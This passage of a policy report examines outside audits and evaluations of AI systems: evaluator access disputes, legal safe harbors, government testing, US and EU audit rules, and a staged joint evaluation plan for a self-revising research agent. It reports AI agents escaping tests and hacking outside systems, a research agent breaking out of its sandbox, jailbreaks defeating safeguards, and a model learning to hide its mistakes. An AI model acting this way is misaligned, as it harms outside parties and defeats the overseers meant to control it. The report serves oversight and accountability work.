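Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. The later agreements are consistent with both replies, but they also show why evaluators were worried.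 SecureBio still needs Anthropic's approval to publish, and Transluce can't report results on OpenAI's internal-only models.

Evaluators had published their own minimum conditions in an open letter in September. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies, and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed the letter, including Geoffrey Hinton.

Concern about retaliation grew after OpenAI fired three employees who worked on safety. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. The three say OpenAI is retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access, and that nobody could explain why this was necessary after the pledge. Another, Tomek Korbak, was the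 technical contact for two of the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to drop quietly.

Neither account establishes whether the dismissals were justified. But the former employees' criticism of the new agreements doesn't depend on that, since Transluce also says it has less access than an employee. The dismissals could also make other employees more cautious about speaking to evaluators, whatever OpenAI intended.

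Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation would not give OpenAI the final say over so much of it. The magazine isn't a neutral observer, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but its description of the assessment's limits is mostly accurate. A limited assessment can still find real faults. It becomes misleading when a company presents it as a judgment on everything the company does.

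### The companies' case for secrecy

AI companies have good reasons to keep some information from the public. Details of a weakness could help an attacker, and details of training methods or computing use could help a competitor. An evaluator who works at one company and then another could carry ideas between them without meaning to. According to Reuters, the companies have discussed having employees observe embedded evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

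Both measures have drawbacks. Employees will say less when a colleague from another department is watching. Few organisations can test the most capable models, so a ban on working for two companies at once could leave some companies without a qualified evaluator. METR's separate team at Anthropic addresses the same concern with less harm, provided that METR enforces the separation.

The hardest cases involve information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk. A new training method may give a company its lead over competitors and also explain why its model has learned to hide mistakes. Brundage and colleagues accept that such details often have to stay confidential. They suggest giving the full report to the board, senior executives and in some cases regulators, and a shorter version to the public. For the research agent, the company could withhold the code of a profitable algorithm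 from the public, but it should disclose that the evaluator found a way out of the sandbox.

### A checklist for reading an outside report

1. Which of the four jobs did the evaluator do? A repeat of the company's tests doesn't establish that those tests were good ones.
2. Which versions, systems and dates does the report cover? Look for the dangerous part that lies outside them, such as an internal model or the programs that an agent has handed over.
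3. Has the system changed since then? For an agent that rewrites itself every week, look for the assumptions behind each finding and check whether they still hold.
4. What did the evaluator see directly, and what did it take on trust? "We found no leaks in the logs" is stronger evidence than "the company told us there were no leaks".
5. Who chose the employees it interviewed, and could others approach it in private?
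6. Who paid, and what else does the evaluator receive from the company or hope to sell it? Free access and future contracts count as well as fees.
7. What did the company refuse to provide or remove from the report? If the report doesn't mention refusals or redactions, check whether the evaluator was allowed to disclose them.
8. Who could stop or delay publication? A right to approve the text is much stronger than a right to remove a password.
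9. Could a participant leave without anyone saying so? If it could, the companies in the report may look better than those that started.
10. Do the conclusions go further than the evidence? "We found no subversion in the records we examined" can be a fair finding, while "the company's models are safe" would need far more access than any of these agreements provides.

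## Dividing the work with universities and governments

An evaluator hired by the company can test the research agent's sandbox but probably doesn't know which attacks a hostile state is preparing. The company also needs universities and governments, and each party should do the work the others can't.

Suppose the agent writes a tool that checks DNA sequences, and the company wants to know whether the tool is dangerous. The company has logs of who uses the tool and for what, as well as internal versions that no customer has seen. A university could run a randomised trial of whether novices get further with the tool, and publish the result even if it embarrasses the company. An intelligence agency might know whether a terrorist group already has everything it needs except a correct sequence, which neither the company nor the university would know, and a government can also order the company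 to stop.

All three have weaknesses. The company wants to sell the agent, the university depends on others for access, and the government may keep its findings secret or go easy on an industry it wants to see win.

### Legal protection for researchers

In 2024, more than 200 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to let outsiders test their systems, according to ReadWrite. Companies ban harmful requests to prevent misuse, but researchers have to make such requests to test whether a model refuses them. The signatories said that researchers' fear of losing their accounts or facing legal action had a "chilling effect" on safety research.

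Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor", in which a company would promise not to sue people or suspend their accounts for good-faith testing that followed its rules for reporting flaws. Because a criminal could claim to be a researcher, they also wanted trusted outside bodies, such as universities, to vet people in advance, and anyone who lost an account to have a fair appeal.

After seeing an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing protection to academic safety research, although it was unclear exactly which activities qualified. Since then, companies have often given access by invitation, as Anthropic did when it shared usage data with three groups. Invited researchers can see far more than the letter asked for, but the company decides whom to invite. California and Illinois now protect whistleblowers at large AI developers, but these protections don't help academics who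 find the same problems from outside.

Several obstacles remain for a university that wants to test the research agent:

- The deployer can't waive the model developer's rules. If the university attacks the agent with the deployer's blessing, the developer could still suspend the deployer's account, so both companies have to agree in writing.
- A promise not to sue binds only the company that makes it. It doesn't cover a test that spills onto someone else's server.
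- Outsiders can't test an internal version unless the company lets them in.
- Testing is expensive. At $2 a run, the 30,000 leak tests would cost $60,000, which is more than many doctoral students earn in a year.

### What government testers can stop

The British and American AI safety institutes published their first joint test of a model in November 2024. The model was an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released in October. Before the release, the institutes examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development, as well as its safeguards. Publicly known jailbreaks got past the safeguards in most of the American institute's tests.

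Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one, AISI, still tests leading models before release, including Claude Mythos 5.2. Its American counterpart is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. A recent executive order created a voluntary federal regime for the most advanced models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

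A bad result from either institute doesn't stop a release by itself. AISI is a research body, not a regulator, and the American regime is voluntary. The company can fix the problem, delay the model or release it anyway. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a stricter system in 2025. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

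Voluntary testing still puts some pressure on companies, because a company that ignores a warning from a government institute will find it hard to claim after an accident that nobody could have known about the danger. This works only if the institute keeps a record of the warning and can eventually disclose it.

Governments may also be able to judge how serious a danger is when a company can only describe it. When AI companies found weaknesses in cryptography, the government assessed the potential damage and concluded that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. An AI company would have trouble reaching that conclusion alone because it doesn't know every sensitive system that relies on a particular code.

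### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine describes its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
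3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The third layer was a change for an administration that had distrusted outside evaluators. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called their assessments "pseudoscience" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding" and the text leaves open making it law later.

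The six companies' commitments had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. They also promised to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees will only "aim" to meet by then.

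*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that there is no deadline for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract with an auditor on 31 December has met its deadline even if the auditor never sees a model. The accord also doesn't name a common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both report a successful audit after very different amounts of checking. A useful next deadline would be for publishing a report that lists what each auditor asked for but did not get.

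### The European Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers that neither institute has. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine the companies that provide them, according to The Next Web. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of it.

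On 4 December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and hacked outside systems. The investigations could show how far the Commission's powers extend. Some lawyers argue that the act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission could restrict a finished model but might have no authority over tests in which an unfinished model breaks into another company's systems.

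### Audits in American law

California has rules for auditors but doesn't yet require audits. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September. From 2029, anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law must register with the state, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registered auditors can't review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports for at least ten years. Those with proven expertise in AI risk can also apply for a voluntary credential as "independent verification organizations". Newsom later ordered the state to publish the criteria for this credential by May 2027.

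An audit may help a company in court. An early version of SB 813, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), required courts to presume that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care unless the injured person could show otherwise. Under the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The change gives companies less reason to pay for an audit, but also less reason to look for an auditor who approves everything.

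*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), an announcement from the Governor of California, recommends that lawmakers require outside testing during training, development and deployment. The proposals, which are not yet law, would also let the state order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, described in the announcement as a model designing its own successor without human input. The research agent might not count as recursive self-improvement, because it rewrites its harness but not its model, and people approve each version.

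Illinois was the first state to require an annual outside audit. From 2028, its law will apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. The auditor checks whether the developer complies, including with its own published safety framework, but doesn't judge whether that framework is strong enough. For example, if the framework promised one hacking test a year for a model that changed every month, the developer could pass by running that one test.

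The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, deals with this weakness for the biggest companies. It has three tiers, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents |
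| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development, over three years | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of compliance with it |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development, over three years | Keep a licensed verifier who judges whether the protections are good enough |

"Good enough" means that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier would have to weigh, say, faster drug discovery against a small chance of a pandemic, and two honest verifiers could easily disagree.

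A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict the model for 45 days on a preliminary finding and for 90 days on a full one, renewable only with a new finding. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

Oversight of an open-ended system depends heavily on which changes to a model require a new report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a model is deployed that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. This definition is nearly circular, so the bill leaves the real criteria to regulations due within 180 days of passage. The bill's examples are things a developer does, such as adding a feature or releasing a model's weights. A tool that an agent writes for itself on a customer's server doesn't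 fit any of them.

The bill went to House committees on 23 July. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own audit rules for AI developers. Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, published a new summary on 19 November under which stronger state laws would survive, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress begins in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

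### Rented models and internal systems

Almost none of these audit rules apply to the company with the research agent, because it rents its model from a developer.

| Rules | Is an outside check compulsory? | A company that rents a model | A system used only inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, only promised | Not covered | Controls are supposed to start during training |
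| EU AI Act | The Commission can evaluate general-purpose models | Covered if it changes the model heavily or uses it for certain high-risk purposes | Often exempt |
| California | No | No duty to get an audit | Risks from the developer's own use count |
| Illinois | Yearly from 2028 | Not covered | The safety framework must cover it |
| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Yearly, and continuous for the biggest | Left to the states | Emergency orders could restrict it |

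The European Commission's guidelines treat a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of the modified model if the change uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. The research agent edits its instructions and tools, which takes almost no training, so its edits would stay below this threshold even if they doubled what the agent could do. The computing power used in training is a reasonable guide to what a newly trained model can do, but it doesn't measure what an agent gains from changes to its instructions and tools.

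An agent that retrains its own weights could be treated differently under the FRONTIER Act, which counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning. A company that lets its agent fine-tune a very large open-weight model might become a frontier developer under the bill without ever training a model from scratch. The company should ask a lawyer before letting the agent change its weights.

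The gap for deployers is partly deliberate, because legislators wanted to regulate the few companies that could cause a catastrophe and spare ordinary businesses. *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) explains that the FRONTIER Act leaves states free to regulate deployers and users. Colorado did so in 2024 for systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home, but in May 2026 it replaced that law with one that mainly requires notice. A research agent doesn't make such decisions, so even the stricter 2024 law would probably not have covered it.

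State laws now do more to cover the AI systems that developers run internally. California's legal definition of catastrophic risk includes a developer's own "use" of a model, according to Counsel Stack, and Illinois requires developers to plan for an internal model that evades oversight. These rules matter because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in an internal OpenAI test.

### Should audits be compulsory?

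Speed is the best argument for self-regulation. The companies in the accord promised to hire auditors about three months after signing, while the first audits in Illinois will not take place until 2028. Companies can also change a testing method in a week, whereas a law that prescribes one may keep it in use long after models have learned to recognise the test.

Industry groups also argue that auditors don't yet have agreed standards. TechNet, which represents technology executives, objected that Illinois would have private auditors make "highly subjective determinations", according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). BSA, a software trade group, called California's framework for verifiers premature. NetChoice, another trade group, warned that an earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act put trade secrets at risk, according to the Washington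 Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

These objections are stronger against audits of subjective questions, such as whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks, than against factual checks, such as whether a monitor was switched on for all of March. Legislators could require the factual audits now and wait for better methods before requiring the subjective ones. The FRONTIER Act already allows redactions to protect trade secrets.

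The case for compulsory audits is that an AI company bears all the losses from a delay but only part of the harm from a disaster, so even honest managers will tend to test too little. A company can also abandon a voluntary promise when competition gets harder, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says industry can't be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Some companies agree, including OpenAI, which endorsed the idea of compulsory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), perhaps partly because a rule for everyone would also slow its competitors.

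Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, favours a market of licensed verifiers who compete on method and answer for real-world outcomes. This would avoid freezing one test into law, but outcomes are a poor way to judge a verifier when disasters are rare. Suppose a careless verifier's clients have a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year and a careful one's have a 0.1% chance. The careless verifier has a

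$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\%$$

chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and in the meantime it can offer cheaper and easier audits. A regulator would learn more by secretly planting faults in a client's system, with the client's agreement, and counting how many each verifier finds.

On balance, audits should be compulsory where a failure could kill people who never agreed to the risk, but the law should not specify which tests to use. This conclusion is based mostly on incentives. Illinois's audits haven't started, so their results can't yet be compared with those of voluntary audits.

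### A joint plan for the research agent

No law requires the company to run a joint evaluation before it offers the agent to the first 20 research groups, so it has to arrange one by contract. Because the evaluation takes eight weeks, the company freezes version 30 for customers and lets the internal agent continue to revise itself under the usual weekly checks. Customers will always be at least eight weeks behind the internal agent because outsiders test each version before customers use it.

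| When | Who | What they test | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | The company | Leaks, the monitor and the stop procedure | All the outside testers, in full |
| Weeks 2–5 | A university | Whether reviewers can find flaws in the programs the agent hands over | The company at once, the public within 30 days |
| Weeks 2–7 | A third-party evaluator | The sandbox, the logs and, through private interviews, what staff actually do | The board in full; the public gets a summary that lists refusals and redactions |
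| Weeks 4–7 | A government institute | Any tools for biology or hacking that the agent has written | The company gets a pass or a specific restriction; the other testers learn which |
| Week 8 | An independent committee of the company's board | Whether the combined evidence supports the safety case | The panel of affected people, then the public |

The company goes first because its tests are the cheapest. If version 30 leaks data in week 1, nobody has wasted money on an outside audit. The government institute starts later because its experts are scarce, and by week 4 the others can tell it which tools it should examine.

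The university tests the weakest step in the safety case, the human review of new programs. It takes 200 of the agent's programs, plants a serious flaw in 50 of them and gives all 200 to the company's reviewers. If they find 45 of the 50 flaws, that matches the 90% detection rate the safety case assumed, but with only 50 flaws the true rate could plausibly be as low as 78%. Reviewers would then miss 22% of flaws instead of 10%, which would more than double the estimated risk. The board should use the 78% figure until the university has tested more programs.

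Any one of the three outside testers can halt the release. Suppose each has a 70% chance of noticing a serious fault, and a 5% chance of objecting to a version that is actually safe. If their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one notices the fault is

$$1 - 0.3^3 \approx 97\%,$$

but they would also delay about 14% of safe versions. If the company required two objections, it would delay fewer than 1% of safe versions but catch only 78% of faulty ones. A needless delay costs a few weeks, so one objection should be enough. The testers are also looking at different things, and a second objection may never come because nobody else examined the faulty part.

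A halt lasts 45 days, the same as a preliminary order under the FRONTIER Act. The tester must show its evidence to the board committee within that time. The committee can lift the halt if it publishes its reasons. If the evidence concerns a possible catastrophe, however, the committee cannot lift the halt, and version 30 stays internal until it passes a new test. If the government's evidence is secret, someone with a security clearance at the evaluator can examine it and tell the committee whether it supports the restriction.

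After the release, some changes require a repeat of only the tests they affect:

- If the developer replaces the underlying model, the company, the evaluator and the institute test the agent again.
- If a new customer version includes a tool that handles passwords, DNA sequences or attack code, the institute tests that tool.
- If the agent gets a new network connection, the evaluator attacks the sandbox again.
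- If the agent starts writing a new kind of program, the university plants flaws in a sample of those.
- After any escape, leak or ignored stop command, everyone whose conclusions relied on the failed protection starts again.

The whole plan runs again every six months even if no change on the list occurs, since 26 small weekly revisions can add up to a large one. The evaluator should decide whether a change is on the list, not the team that wants to ship the next version. The program that already records the differences between versions can send them to the evaluator each week.

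A national institute may not have time to test a medium-sized company's agent. The company could then ask the model's developer what government testers found, and hire a specialist laboratory to examine the agent's own tools. Neither step replaces classified knowledge of who might misuse those tools, so the company should leave any biology or hacking tools out of the customer version.

Nothing in the plan is binding until the company commits to it. The company can make the halt binding by writing it into its contracts with the 20 research groups. The groups would then not have to pay for any version released over an outside tester's objection, unless the committee had properly lifted the halt.
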